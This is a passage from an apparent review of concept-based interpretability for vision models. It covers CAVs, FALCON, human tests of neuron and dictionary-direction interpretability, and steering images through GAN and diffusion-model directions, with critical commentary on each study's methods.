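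Step 4 of TCAV would catch this simple case, but only if the CAV points in the right direction. If the bright example pictures also show more stripes, the linear classifier might learn (0, 0.6, 0.8) instead. Moving along this direction raises the zebra score by 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, so brightness gets a TCAV score of 1 although the image classifier never uses brightness. Repeating the test with new random pictures would not help, because the biased examples stay the same.

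Several recent papers deal with this weakness. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that a CAV also depends on which random pictures are used and on chance in training the linear classifier. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (2025) objects that researchers fit each CAV without considering the directions of correlated concepts. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) discusses pattern-based CAVs, which are meant to capture the writing direction and are less sensitive to noise. These can still mix concepts that occur together, so researchers usually have to take all the examples from one class.

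Freiesleben proposes a stricter test, in which part of a network represents a concept only if it responds to instances of the concept and removing or manipulating it changes the concept's role in the prediction. He applies this test to the neurons that Bau and colleagues matched with concepts. In a follow-up study, removing neurons lowered the accuracy for a class by only about 8% on average, although the drop reached 50% in one case. He takes this as evidence against the claim that single neurons represent concepts. It is weaker evidence against the claim that directions do, because up to 37 neurons in one network matched "airplane", and a direction can combine all of them.

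### Directions from text

Collecting example pictures for every concept is slow. In *Text2Concept*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) get directions from words instead, using CLIP's shared space for pictures and text. Like Yadid and colleagues, they fit a linear map from another encoder's embeddings to CLIP's. They can then compare any picture's mapped embedding with CLIP's embedding of a phrase such as "red food".

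This also gives a reading direction in the original space. If the map turns *h* into *Mh* + *b* and the phrase has the vector *t*, the dot product of *Mh* + *b* and *t* is *h* · (*M*ᵀ*t*) plus a constant, so the phrase corresponds to the direction *M*ᵀ*t*, apart from scaling. When the researchers sorted pictures by "red food", American lobsters ranked near the top, and pictures of uncooked lobsters had the lowest values within that class.

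Moayeri and colleagues then tested encoders on 17 broad categories, such as insects and carnivores, without giving them any labelled examples. Vision transformers that had learned without labels reached 85% accuracy. On RIVAL10, a dataset with labels for 28 visual attributes, a picture with an attribute scored higher on the phrase for that attribute than a picture without it about 80% of the time. This is well above the 50% expected by chance, but too unreliable for checking a single picture.

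The researchers also trained a linear classifier to recognise RIVAL10's classes from the 28 attribute values alone. Its accuracy was 93.8%, close to the 94.5% achieved with the true attribute labels. The classifier could reach this accuracy even if the values measured the attributes imperfectly, because any 28 directions retain a good deal of an embedding's information. Random directions might separate the classes well too. Lee and colleagues describe a similar problem, called concept leakage, in networks that must pass their information through named concepts. The concept values can also carry other information that helps with the task.

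### From a direction to a concept

The opposite approach starts from a direction and looks for words that describe it. Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, automated this with a method called FALCON, which they applied mainly to single coordinates of the embedding:

1. Find the pictures with high values on the coordinate, and crop each one to the region that contributes most.
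2. Use CLIP to find the five best-matching captions for each crop in a collection of about 400 million.
3. Score each word by its best match for each picture, averaged over the pictures. A word whose best matches for three pictures are 0.30, 0.24 and none scores 0.18.
4. Find pictures that have similar embeddings but low values on this coordinate, and discard the words that also describe them.

The last step is important because the pictures with the highest values usually share several properties. One coordinate had high values for pictures of komondors, large white dogs with corded coats. The highest-scoring words were "white" and "dog", but they also described pictures with low values. FALCON discarded them and kept "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded".

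In a study with online workers, FALCON's five best words for each coordinate that received a name had a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 0.84, so people mostly agreed with them. But Kalibhat and colleagues report that single coordinates explain less than 20% of the embedding space. They considered only coordinates with high values for more than ten pictures, which excluded about 80%, and people could find no common theme for some of the rest. One coordinate of a DINO network responded to both mushrooms and water towers.

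The 20% figure depends partly on the threshold the researchers chose for a high value. It also applies to coordinates, and earlier sections described other directions that match concepts better. Similarly, Kalibhat and colleagues found that pictures with high values on two coordinates at once had much more in common than pictures with a high value on only one. In the earlier example of superposition, the first coordinate was high for both cat faces and car fronts, but only cat faces were also high on the second. However, any added condition narrows the set of pictures, so some of the improvement would occur even if the two coordinates had no special connection.

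FALCON still describes a coordinate from the images where its value is highest, so it doesn't show what moderate values mean. Captions also can't name a pattern that nobody has described, such as a non-robust feature.

### Different pictures, different explanations

The choice of pictures affects both approaches. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, explained a single scene classifier using two probe datasets, which are collections of pictures with labelled concepts. ADE20k has 19,733 pictures and Pascal has 10,103. The classifier stayed the same, but the explanations changed:

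- One simple method explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, and by plaything and road with Pascal.
- Of 123 neurons that Network Dissection labelled with both datasets, 60 received very different labels. Neuron 239 was a pool-table detector according to ADE20k and a horse detector according to Pascal.
- For 32 concepts, the CAVs from the two datasets had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08.

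The CAVs are the most surprising case because they detected concepts well. On a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfect ranking scores 100, they averaged 92 on ADE20k and 88 on Pascal. Two directions can be almost at right angles and still detect the same concept. If every picture with a bed has the embedding (1, 1) and every other picture has (0, 0), both (1, 0) and (0, 1) detect beds perfectly. So good detection doesn't show that someone has found *the* direction for a concept.

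Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the differences come from what the datasets contain. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal pictures but only 0.5% of ADE20k pictures. They recommend probe datasets that resemble the classifier's training data, but few datasets have suitable labels.

Image generators could supply the missing examples. Astolfi, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Framework for Evaluating Zero-Shot Image Generation in Concept-based Explainability*, using 41 concepts, three generators and four classifiers. For each concept, they compared the CAV from generated images with the CAV from real ones. The average cosine similarity was 0.54 for both Flux 1.1 and GPT-Image-1, and 0.59 for Stable Diffusion 3.5. Similarity varied a lot between concepts, and for cast iron no generator exceeded 0.31.

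These similarities are much higher than the 0.08 between two real datasets, but the studies used different classifiers and calculated their vectors differently. Comparing against a second set of real pictures would have shown how much of the mismatch came from the generators. Astolfi and colleagues found that CAVs from different batches of generated pictures agreed more closely than CAVs from batches of real ones. They take this as a sign that the generated pictures lack variety. A generator could therefore make a CAV look more stable while covering less of the concept.

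### Concepts that are harder than the classes they explain

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "bathtub" suggests that the network recognises these objects first and then infers the room. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested whether this is plausible by measuring how easily a linear classifier can learn each concept from the embeddings of an ImageNet network. They used normalised average precision, which adjusts for some concepts being much rarer than others.

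The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden, the collection that Bau and colleagues assembled, and 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers use those concepts to explain. For a set of bird pictures, the median was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, higher than all five concepts that one method used to explain it: toilet (39.9%), shower (18.8%), countertop (12.6%), bathtub (11.1%) and screen door (9.6%).

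The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because all the scene classifier's layers were trained to recognise them, while only a linear classifier on a fixed network was trained for the concepts. But embeddings from a network trained on scenes gave similar results for the concepts. A bathtub might also be hard to detect when it fills only a corner of the picture, even if it helps whenever the network does detect it. The result makes an explanation built mainly from such concepts doubtful, but doesn't rule out that the network uses bathtubs. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class.

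### How many concepts people can handle

Some of these methods draw on hundreds of concepts, and Network Dissection uses all of Broden's. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked 125 online participants to use explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. Participants marked which concepts a picture contained, and these marks determined a score for each of four possible scene classes. A comparison group instead saw ten example pictures for each class.

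| Explanation | Present concepts that people marked | Median time per picture | Correct predictions of the model's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | (no concepts) | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

Guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Predictions made with concepts were hardly more accurate than those made with example pictures and took longer, and the differences in accuracy were small compared with the variation between participants. People also missed more than a quarter of the concepts even when there were only eight, so some of Broden's concepts may not fully meet the condition that people can recognise them.

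When participants chose between explanations of different lengths, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts, and 6% preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore suggest an upper limit of 32. This limit is based on preference, because the recognition task didn't test more than 32 concepts. In that task, recognition dropped most between 8 and 16 concepts.

The limit applies to what one person has to check at a time, so a large dictionary could still be usable if each picture needs only a few of its entries. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) keeps explanations short by arranging concepts in a tree. It describes a picture of a cat by a single path, such as animal, mammal, cat. The direction for each step is the difference between the embeddings of the narrower and the broader term. The difference between "polar bear"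 and "bear", for example, might correspond to white fur.

Earlier methods could include "vehicle" in the explanation of a cat because they picked concepts without accounting for how they were related. The new method recovered the correct concepts more often, with competitive classification accuracy. But because it allows only concepts on one path, it would leave out a real vehicle next to the cat, or a background that the classifier relied on.

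## How well people understand the directions found in vision models

Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to find concepts that already had names. A direction learned from embeddings has no name at first, so researchers show people pictures with high values along it and test what people can do with that information. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) measures people's judgements to determine whether a feature is interpretable, because nobody has found conditions that exactly define many everyday categories.

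### Choosing between two pictures

*Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) introduced a forced-choice test that later studies copied. A participant sees nine pictures that produce very high values on a neuron and nine that produce very low values, then picks which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, belongs with the high-value set. Guessing would be right half the time.

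Ten people took this test on neurons from InceptionV1. They were right 92% of the time when the examples were photographs, and 82% when the examples were synthetic pictures optimised to excite or suppress the neuron. Without any examples they did little better than chance. Neurons that earlier researchers had picked out as easy to interpret were not significantly easier than randomly chosen ones. In a further experiment with 23 people, experts in neural networks did no better than lay participants.

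Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used the test to find out whether larger networks and training sets make neurons easier to understand. They tested about 84 neurons in each of nine models, and 76,000 responses passed their quality checks. The models ranged from InceptionV1, with 6.8 million weights, to a ConvNeXt with 89 million, and included two CLIP models trained on 400 million captioned pictures. With photographs as examples, people scored around 80% on all nine. No model beat InceptionV1, the oldest, and most differences between models were not significant. The researchers concluded that increasing scale does not automatically make models more interpretable.

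The 80% accuracy applies only to pictures with extreme values. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two of the models with less extreme photographs, starting near the 99th percentile of the neuron's values. Even at that level, accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic examples it fell almost to chance. People had learned to recognise the pictures that produce a neuron's most extreme values, but not to predict its value for ordinary ones. This is a serious limitation for the embedding definition, because a feature has a value for every picture.

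### Neurons against dictionary directions

Single neurons may also be the wrong thing to test, since superposition can make one neuron respond to several unrelated things. In *Local vs Distributed Representations*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) compared neurons with directions from a dictionary. For each of 80 neurons in a ResNet-50, they collected the 300 photographs that activated it most, then used non-negative matrix factorisation to describe the layer's output for those photographs as sums of ten directions. They chose whichever of the ten was most often the strongest.

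They recruited 560 people for three forced-choice experiments and analysed 15,720 responses from the 393 who passed their checks:

| Experiment | People analysed | Correct with neurons | Correct with directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test | 138 | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| Low-value examples from similar classes | 133 | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| Photographs and synthetic pictures together | 122 | 74.1% | 80.0% |

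People found the directions significantly easier to understand than neurons in all three experiments, and the difference grew in deeper layers. Zeroing a direction also usually lowered the class score more than zeroing a neuron, except in the earliest group of layers.

The comparison somewhat favours the directions, because each one is the dominant pattern among a neuron's top pictures. A neuron's other nine directions could be harder to understand, and a full account of the neuron would need them. Colin and colleagues call the test only a "loose proxy" for interpretability. It measures whether a set of pictures looks coherent, and people can group pictures correctly without being able to explain what they share.

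The middle experiment addressed another weakness. If the high-value examples show fish and the low-value ones show monkeys, a participant can reject a new picture of a monkey without knowing what the neuron detects. The researchers therefore looked for low-value examples from the same classes as the high-value ones, or from related classes. They only partly succeeded, and suspected that participants could still answer this way.

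### How much people can get by elimination

Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) measured the shortcut directly in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*. They took two models that Zimmermann and colleagues had tested and replaced the high-value examples with pictures from the middle of each neuron's range. These pictures reveal almost nothing about what the neuron detects, so people should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, ViT-B/32. Borowski's participants had scored close to chance without any examples, so the extra accuracy probably comes from the low-value examples.

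The correction puts the transformer ahead of the ResNet-50. The ResNet-50 originally scored higher, at 83% to the transformer's 80%, but it is 23 points above its baseline, while the transformer is about 26 points above its own.

However, subtraction is only one way to correct the scores. If people understand a share *k* of the trials and rely on elimination for the rest, their accuracy is *k* + (1 − *k*) × baseline. This gives a *k* of 57.5% for the ResNet-50 and 56.9% for the transformer, so by this calculation the models are nearly equal. The control therefore shows that raw scores from different models aren't comparable, but it is weak evidence that the transformer's neurons are easier to understand.

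### Pointing and describing

Colin and colleagues replaced the forced choice with two tasks that have no wrong option to eliminate. They tested six vision transformers. ViT-S and the larger ViT-B are supervised, meaning they learned from class labels. The researchers call the other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, foundation models because they serve as a starting point for many applications.

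For each model, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the patch embeddings from the end of the network. To choose comparable directions from dictionaries with thousands of entries, they fitted a linear readout to each model and took one ImageNet photograph from each of 559 broad groups of classes. For each photograph, they picked the three directions that contributed most to the readout's prediction, which gave between 545 and 1,305 different directions per model.

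For each direction, a participant saw one synthetic picture, nine photographs with high values, and nine heat maps showing where the direction was active in the photographs. In the pointing task, the participant clicked where the same thing should appear in a new photograph. In the describing task, the participant wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people who passed the checks.

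To score a click, the researchers computed a heat map for the new photograph by hiding random parts of it and recording how the direction's value changed. Let *p* be the share of pixels whose heat is no higher than at the clicked point, and let *m* be the same share for the map's average heat. The score is

- 0.5 × *p* / *m* if the clicked point is cooler than average
- 0.5 + 0.5 × (*p* − *m*) / (1 − *m*) otherwise

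Suppose a direction is active in a small area, so that 80% of the pixels are cooler than average and *m* is 0.8. A click on a pixel hotter than 95% of the map scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.2 = 0.875. A click on a pixel hotter than 40% of the map scores 0.25.

Colin and colleagues describe 0.5 as chance, but it is the score for clicking on a point of average heat. Clicks spread evenly over the picture would average 0.75 − 0.5*m*, which is 0.35 in this example. But people don't click at random. Someone who understood nothing could click on the main object and might often score well, because the researchers had chosen directions that help to classify the photograph. Repeating the task with uninformative examples, as in the forced-choice control, would have shown how well such clicks can score.

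To score each description's plausibility, the researchers cut a small square from each of the nine photographs, centred on the hottest point, and averaged the cosine similarity between CLIP's embedding of the description and its embeddings of the squares. Descriptions paired with squares for other directions averaged 0.19. To measure agreement, the researchers used a text encoder to compare different people's descriptions of the same direction. The describing task covered about 300 directions per model.

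### Which directions people understood

The table gives the median pointing, plausibility and agreement scores, with pointing multiplied by 100, and the average confidence.

| Model | Pointing | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S (supervised) | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B (supervised) | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
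| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

ViT-B, which is about the same size as the four foundation models, beat all of them on pointing, plausibility and agreement. Subtracting the baseline of 0.19 from the plausibility scores makes the proportional gap between them clearer, with ViT-B at 0.083 and SigLIP at 0.063.

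People felt most confident about DINOv2's directions but were worst at pointing to them. Fel and colleagues found that some of these directions respond to the background around an animal, which may be one reason people clicked in the wrong place.

Colin and colleagues checked whether the pointing scores depended on how they made the heat maps. When they scored the same clicks with maps from another method, ViT-B stayed first with 73.8, but its lead over DINOv3 shrank from 6.4 points to 1.4, and ViT-S fell behind both DINOv3 and CLIP. DINOv2 and SigLIP remained at the bottom, so their low scores are a firmer result than the gap between ViT-B and the better foundation models.

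They also trained a second autoencoder for each model, because different runs can find different directions. Only about half of the directions for CLIP and DINOv3 had a reasonably close match in the second autoencoder, compared with about 80% for ViT-B and 84% for DINOv2. Counting only the matched directions changed no pointing score by more than 3.3 points.

CLIP's own directions did not score highest, even though the study used CLIP to score the descriptions, which could have favored them. Six other image-text encoders also ranked the two supervised models at the top and SigLIP at the bottom. The order of the other models is less certain, and CLIP dropped to fifth with one of the encoders.

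It is harder to rule out a weakness that all these encoders share. If a direction responds to dogs' ears, "dog" fits the pictures well but doesn't identify what the direction detects. The small squares reduce this problem. In one example, "stingray" and "stingray's bulging eyes" scored the same against whole pictures, but the more specific phrase scored higher against the squares. Unlike FALCON, though, the score doesn't compare the description with pictures that have low values. Agreement between people doesn't depend on CLIP, but people can also agree on a description that is too broad.

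The set-up may favour the supervised models too. The photographs, the autoencoders' training data and the readout that selected the directions all came from ImageNet. Directions from a classifier trained on labels are likely to match kinds of object that people can name, and ImageNet photographs usually show one such object clearly. The foundation models were trained on much more varied pictures, so some of their directions might be easier to understand with examples from outside ImageNet.

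### What goes with understandable directions

Colin and colleagues then looked for properties of the models that correlated with higher scores. One property they tested was performance on three tasks: classifying ImageNet pictures, outlining objects and surfaces, and deciding which patches belong to the same object. Performance on these tasks did not correlate significantly with pointing, plausibility or agreement. They conclude that interpretability and capability are largely independent.

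Six models are too few to support that conclusion. With six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level in an exact test, so the test could miss even a strong relationship. The correlations with classification and outlining were all negative, from −0.48 to −0.77, as one would expect if the directions in more capable models were harder to understand. Such a trade-off therefore remains possible, though the data don't establish it.

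The strongest positive correlations were with locality, or how far a direction's activity concentrates in a small part of the picture. For a heat map with *n* pixels, the measure is

(√*n* − *S* / *L*) / (√*n* − 1)

where *S* is the sum of the values and *L* is the square root of the sum of their squares. With four pixels, the values (1, 1, 1, 1) give 0, (1, 1, 0, 0) give 0.59, and (1, 0, 0, 0) give 1. The correlation with locality was 0.91 for pointing, 0.99 for plausibility and 0.82 for agreement. The paper labels these as rank correlations, but six scores without ties can't produce 0.99, so at least some are probably ordinary correlations.

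It makes sense that a direction active only on an ear is easier for people to understand than one active over half the scene. DINOv3, whose training includes a term that keeps patch embeddings local, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 in the pointing task. But Zimmermann and colleagues had found no reliable link between how concentrated a neuron's activity was and how well people did in the forced choice. People don't have to locate anything in that test, which might explain the difference. Zimmermann and colleagues also had far more than six data points, because they compared individual neurons.

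The other property that went with higher scores was agreement with people's broad similarity judgements, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass. Its correlations with the three measures were 0.84 to 0.85 on the THINGS dataset, but 0.6 to 0.71 and not significant on the dataset from *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025). Agreement on fine distinctions, such as between two kinds of butterfly, showed no clear relationship to the scores. The study reports more than 30 correlations, so one or two could pass the usual significance threshold by chance.

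### The dimensions behind similarity judgements

Researchers can also use similarity judgements to compare networks with people without first naming any direction. In the odd-one-out task behind the THINGS data, a person sees three pictures and picks the one least like the others. Researchers can apply the same task to a network by computing the similarity of each pair of embeddings and counting the picture outside the most similar pair as the odd one out.

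*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) reports that models trained on pictures with text usually agreed with people's choices better than models trained on ImageNet, which made many errors even on triplets where people's choices are very consistent. But SigLIP, which also learned from pictures with text, came near the bottom in both of Colin's tasks. This suggests that a network's similarity judgments can broadly match people's even when its individual directions are hard to understand.

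In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) studied what such choices are based on, using 4.7 million human choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. They also computed 20 million choices for VGG-16 from its embeddings just before the readout. From each set, they learned a small number of dimensions that predict the choices. Each dimension gives every picture a value of zero or more. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. A linear function of the embedding accounted for over 75% of the variation in each network dimension, so each is close to a value along a reading direction.

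Two raters sorted the dimensions by content without knowing which came from the network. Most of the human dimensions described what things are, such as food or animals. More of the network's dimensions described how things look, such as round or green, or mixed the two. The raters also found the network's dimensions less interpretable overall. Part of the difference may come from the task, since people know what the objects are for and may use this knowledge when they choose.

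Mahner and colleagues paired the network's dimensions with the most similar human ones and found differences that the usual checks had missed. Many of the network's dimensions looked familiar, and those checks supported their labels. Heat maps highlighted the expected parts of pictures, and synthetic pictures with high values showed the expected properties. But the network's "animal" dimension had very low values for some pictures of animals and high values for cages and mesh. Its "string" dimension included objects that weren't string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved. The top pictures for the paired dimensions looked alike, and the differences appeared only in pictures with a high value on one dimension and a low value on the other.

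People may also use different parts of an embedding for different kinds of object. *Modeling Human Concepts with Subspaces in Deep Vision Models* (Bavaresco, Truong and Hasson, 2025) studied five categories: animals, vehicles and other transport, fruits, furniture and vegetables. For each category, people had rated the similarity of pairs of pictures, drawn from a set of 120, on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers ranked the 4,096 coordinates of a VGG-19 embedding by how much each helped match these ratings, then kept the set that gave the best match.

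For animals, 869 coordinates were enough to raise the share of variation explained from 0.34 to 0.60. For furniture, 703 coordinates raised it from 0.07 to 0.19. Some improvement is inevitable when the coordinates are chosen and tested on the same ratings, though the group had shown in earlier work that the gains carry over to new data.

Only one coordinate was selected for all five categories. Random lists of the same lengths would share about 0.5 on average, so there is no sign of a common core. Fruits and vegetables were the clear exception among the pairs, with about twice the overlap expected by chance. When the researchers split the ratings of similar animals into random halves, each half yielded largely the same coordinates, so the selections weren't just noise.

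Different coordinates can carry the same information, so Bavaresco and colleagues also compared the main direction of variation that each category's list of coordinates produced across 50,000 other photographs. The correlation was 0.90 between fruits and vegetables and 0.14 between fruits and transport, which supports the idea that some categories use different subspaces. The result for furniture is less clear. Its correlation with animals was −0.62, which the researchers count as a difference. But the sign of such a direction is arbitrary, so the two lists may share an axis that runs from natural to man-made things. The researchers' other comparisons did separate furniture from the other categories.

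A direction can matter a lot when people compare animals but hardly at all when they compare chairs. Cosine similarity over the whole embedding doesn't account for this, because it uses every coordinate for every category.

A much larger comparison suggests that people are more likely to understand dimensions that many vision models share. In *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026) extracted 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other models. Online participants labelled 1,059 of these dimensions as being about meaning, appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the dimensions most specific to one model and 4% of the most widely shared.

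This fits Zhou and Klindt's finding that clearer units have closer counterparts in other networks. The widely shared dimensions also predicted people's odd-one-out choices better, with 42% correct compared with 37% for the more specific dimensions and 33% for guessing. Neither a model's size nor its ImageNet accuracy predicted how widely its dimensions were shared. This result indirectly supports the view that more capable models aren't automatically easier to understand, and it is based on far more than six models.

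The obscure dimensions are also important. Mahner and colleagues removed dimensions one at a time and measured how much worse the rest described the similarities between pictures. Shared and model-specific dimensions mattered about equally. Much of what makes two embeddings similar may therefore be something people can't name.

### Recognising a feature and bringing it about

These tests cover most of what makes a concept human-realisable. The forced choice tests whether people can recognise a property in new pictures, though mainly in extreme ones. Pointing also tests whether they can tell where it appears, and the agreement scores test whether they describe it in similar ways. But none of the tests has people change a picture to raise or lower its value along a direction.

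Colin and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which Zimmermann and colleagues asked people to predict how an intervention, such as covering part of a picture, would affect a neuron's value. Synthetic examples helped people answer, but not significantly more than photographs did. Participants predicted the effect of a change that someone else had chosen, which is easier than working out what to change.

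In their 2025 study, Mahner and colleagues altered the colour, shape or background of pictures, and the network's dimensions mostly responded as their labels suggested. The researchers already knew the labels and could measure the results. Someone who had seen only the pictures with the highest values along a direction might do worse, even after pointing and describing correctly, because those pictures can share properties that don't affect the value.

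## Acting on a direction: editing images, steering models and correcting errors

Someone who has found a direction can use it to edit pictures, to change a model's output, or to stop a classifier from relying on the wrong cue. Each of these involves adding a multiple of a vector to an embedding. In the earlier two-number example, the embedding (3, 1) gave a zebra probability of 0.73. If the writing direction for stripes is (0, 1), adding two units of stripes gives (3, 3) and raises the probability to 0.95.

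Moving along a reading direction can also change other properties, as in the stripes and grass example, so Doumanoglou and colleagues use writing directions to intervene on a network. They used them to change predictions and to correct a flawed model, although they tested the correction only in a toy setting.

### Turning up a unit and looking at the result

Moving an embedding doesn't produce a picture. A researcher could adjust a photograph's pixels until its embedding reaches the new point, but Ilyas and colleagues showed that such changes can leave a picture looking much the same. Connecting the classifier to an image generator is more informative.

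Wehrheim, Osuna-Vargas and Kaschube (2024), in *Linking in Style*, used StyleGAN-XL, a GAN that can generate pictures of every ImageNet class from a list of numbers called a style code. They connected it to several classifiers, mainly a ResNet-50:

1. They generated 5,000 pictures for each of several classes and kept the style code of each one.
2. They passed the pictures through the classifier and recorded the embeddings.
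3. They fitted a linear map that predicts the style code from the embedding.
4. To inspect a unit, they varied its value in a picture's embedding between the lowest and highest values observed, and generated a picture from each predicted style code.

One unit changed the cap size of several kinds of fungus, and others changed colour or apparent gender. To examine all 2,048 units, the researchers trained a program to outline parts of an animal and measured how much each part changed. In pictures of dogs, a few units changed mainly one part, such as the legs or ears, while others changed several together, such as the snout, ears and head. Some units also affected classification. One altered the class probabilities of four of the five breeds examined, along with visible features such as colour and snout length, but hardly affected Border Collies.

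These pictures depend on the generator as well as the classifier. An embedding leaves out many of the details a picture needs, so the map and the generator fill in those that usually accompany that embedding in generated pictures. If long ears and brown fur often occur together in the generated dogs, turning up a unit that responds only to ears could also darken the fur. Some directions may have no visible effect, because a linear map from 2,048 numbers to 512, the usual length of a StyleGAN code, ignores at least 1,536 dimensions of the embedding. A generator of natural-looking pictures probably also can't reproduce the patterns invisible to people that classifiers sometimes use.

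One check is to pass the edited picture back through the classifier. Wehrheim and colleagues did this to measure class probabilities, which showed that some of the edits matter to the classifier. A stricter test would measure whether the chosen unit rose by the intended amount while the others stayed the same. When the researchers moved a pug's embedding towards "Chihuahua", the prediction flipped between two pictures that looked the same. The classifier may not have relied on a difference people can't see, because probabilities change fastest near the boundary between two classes. So far the method works only on generated pictures, and it does not extend to vision transformers.

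*Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) trains the concepts and their connection to the generator together. An existing classifier and a StyleGAN2 generator stay fixed. A small network turns the classifier's internal values into 64 or 256 concept values, only a few of which should be high for any picture. A linear readout predicts the class from these values, and a "concept translator" turns them into a style code. Training rewards the system for matching the classifier's predictions and reconstructing the original picture.

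To see what a concept represents, a user multiplies its value by up to about 4 and compares the new picture with the reconstruction. Increasing one bird concept enlarged the red eye typical of bronzed cowbirds. Increasing one face concept produced both squinting eyes and a beard. At much higher values, the pictures become unreliable.

The researchers also set the most relevant concepts to zero, generated a new picture, and measured how much the probability of the predicted class fell. As a control, they set the same number of randomly chosen concepts to zero.

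| Pictures | Accuracy of original classifier | Accuracy with concepts | Median fall, relevant concepts | Median fall, random concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (young or old) | 87.7% | 87.7% | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Birds (200 species) | 80.6% | 79.4% | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Cars (196 models) | 82.3% | 79.9% | 0.16 | 0.04 |

The falls are good evidence that the system uses these concepts, but they come from comparing two generated pictures. Part of the training rewards reconstructions that the classifier puts in the same class as the original. When Parekh and colleagues gave this reward more weight, the falls grew but the reconstructions looked less like the originals. The translator may therefore have learned to add a cue to such a picture because the classifier responds to it.

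### Intervening inside a diffusion model

Directions inside the generator itself can be used without a translator. In *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models*, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) looked for such directions in Stable Diffusion 1.4, a text-to-image model. They trained separate SAEs for three parts of the network at the start, middle and end of the generation process. Each SAE learned to rebuild the vector that one part of the network adds at each position in the picture.

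To label the directions, the researchers generated pictures from 40,000 prompts and used other vision models to name and outline the objects in them. They then compared each outline with the area where a direction had been active, using the overlap measure from Network Dissection. A direction got an object's name if it scored above 0.5, a much stricter threshold than the 0.04 that Bau and colleagues used for neurons. To score above 0.5, two areas of 100 pixels each would have to share at least 67 pixels.

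The labelled directions made it possible to predict a picture's layout surprisingly early. During the first step, when the model's output still showed nothing recognisable, the predicted outlines already overlapped with the final objects by about 0.26 on the same measure. By the middle of the process, the predictions had almost stopped improving.

Tinaz and colleagues then tried two kinds of intervention. In one, they added an object's directions in one quarter of the picture and subtracted them elsewhere, to try to confine a bee, a book or a dog to that quarter. In the other, they added a single direction everywhere to give the picture a cartoon, painting or beach look.

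| Stage | Confining an object to one quarter | Changing the style |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Works if the push is strong | Changes the layout but doesn't produce the style |
| Middle | Fails and distorts the picture | Works and keeps the layout |
| Final | Changes only small details | Changes only fine texture |

In one middle-stage attempt to move a large book, the book stayed where it was and a teacup in the target quarter turned into another book. The early interventions had to be strong, probably because information can bypass the edited part of the network through other connections. The researchers expect diffusion models built as transformers to avoid much of this problem.

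The order fits the critical windows in the car pictures, where background and size settled before colour. But the early failure to change the style is less certain than it appears in the table, because the researchers chose the style directions at the middle stage and found counterparts for the other stages by comparing the names of the associated objects. An early direction associated with the same objects may not represent a cartoon look.

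A direction in a generator is better suited to editing than a classifier direction because it acts through the same computation that draws the picture. However, it belongs to one part of the network at one stage, and measuring a finished photograph with it would require adding noise and running the diffusion model. A classifier direction can measure any picture in one pass, whichever generator made it. The two directions can differ even if both are labeled "dog", so an engineer who edits with one and measures with the other should first check that their values rise and fall together.

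### Starting from people's words

In the experiments above, researchers started with a direction and then looked for its meaning. In *Toward a Visual Concept Vocabulary for GAN Latent Space*, Schwettmann, Hernandez and colleagues (2021) instead constructed directions from people's descriptions. They worked with BigGAN, a GAN trained on pictures of places, and four kinds of scene: cottages, kitchens, lakes and medinas (outdoor markets).

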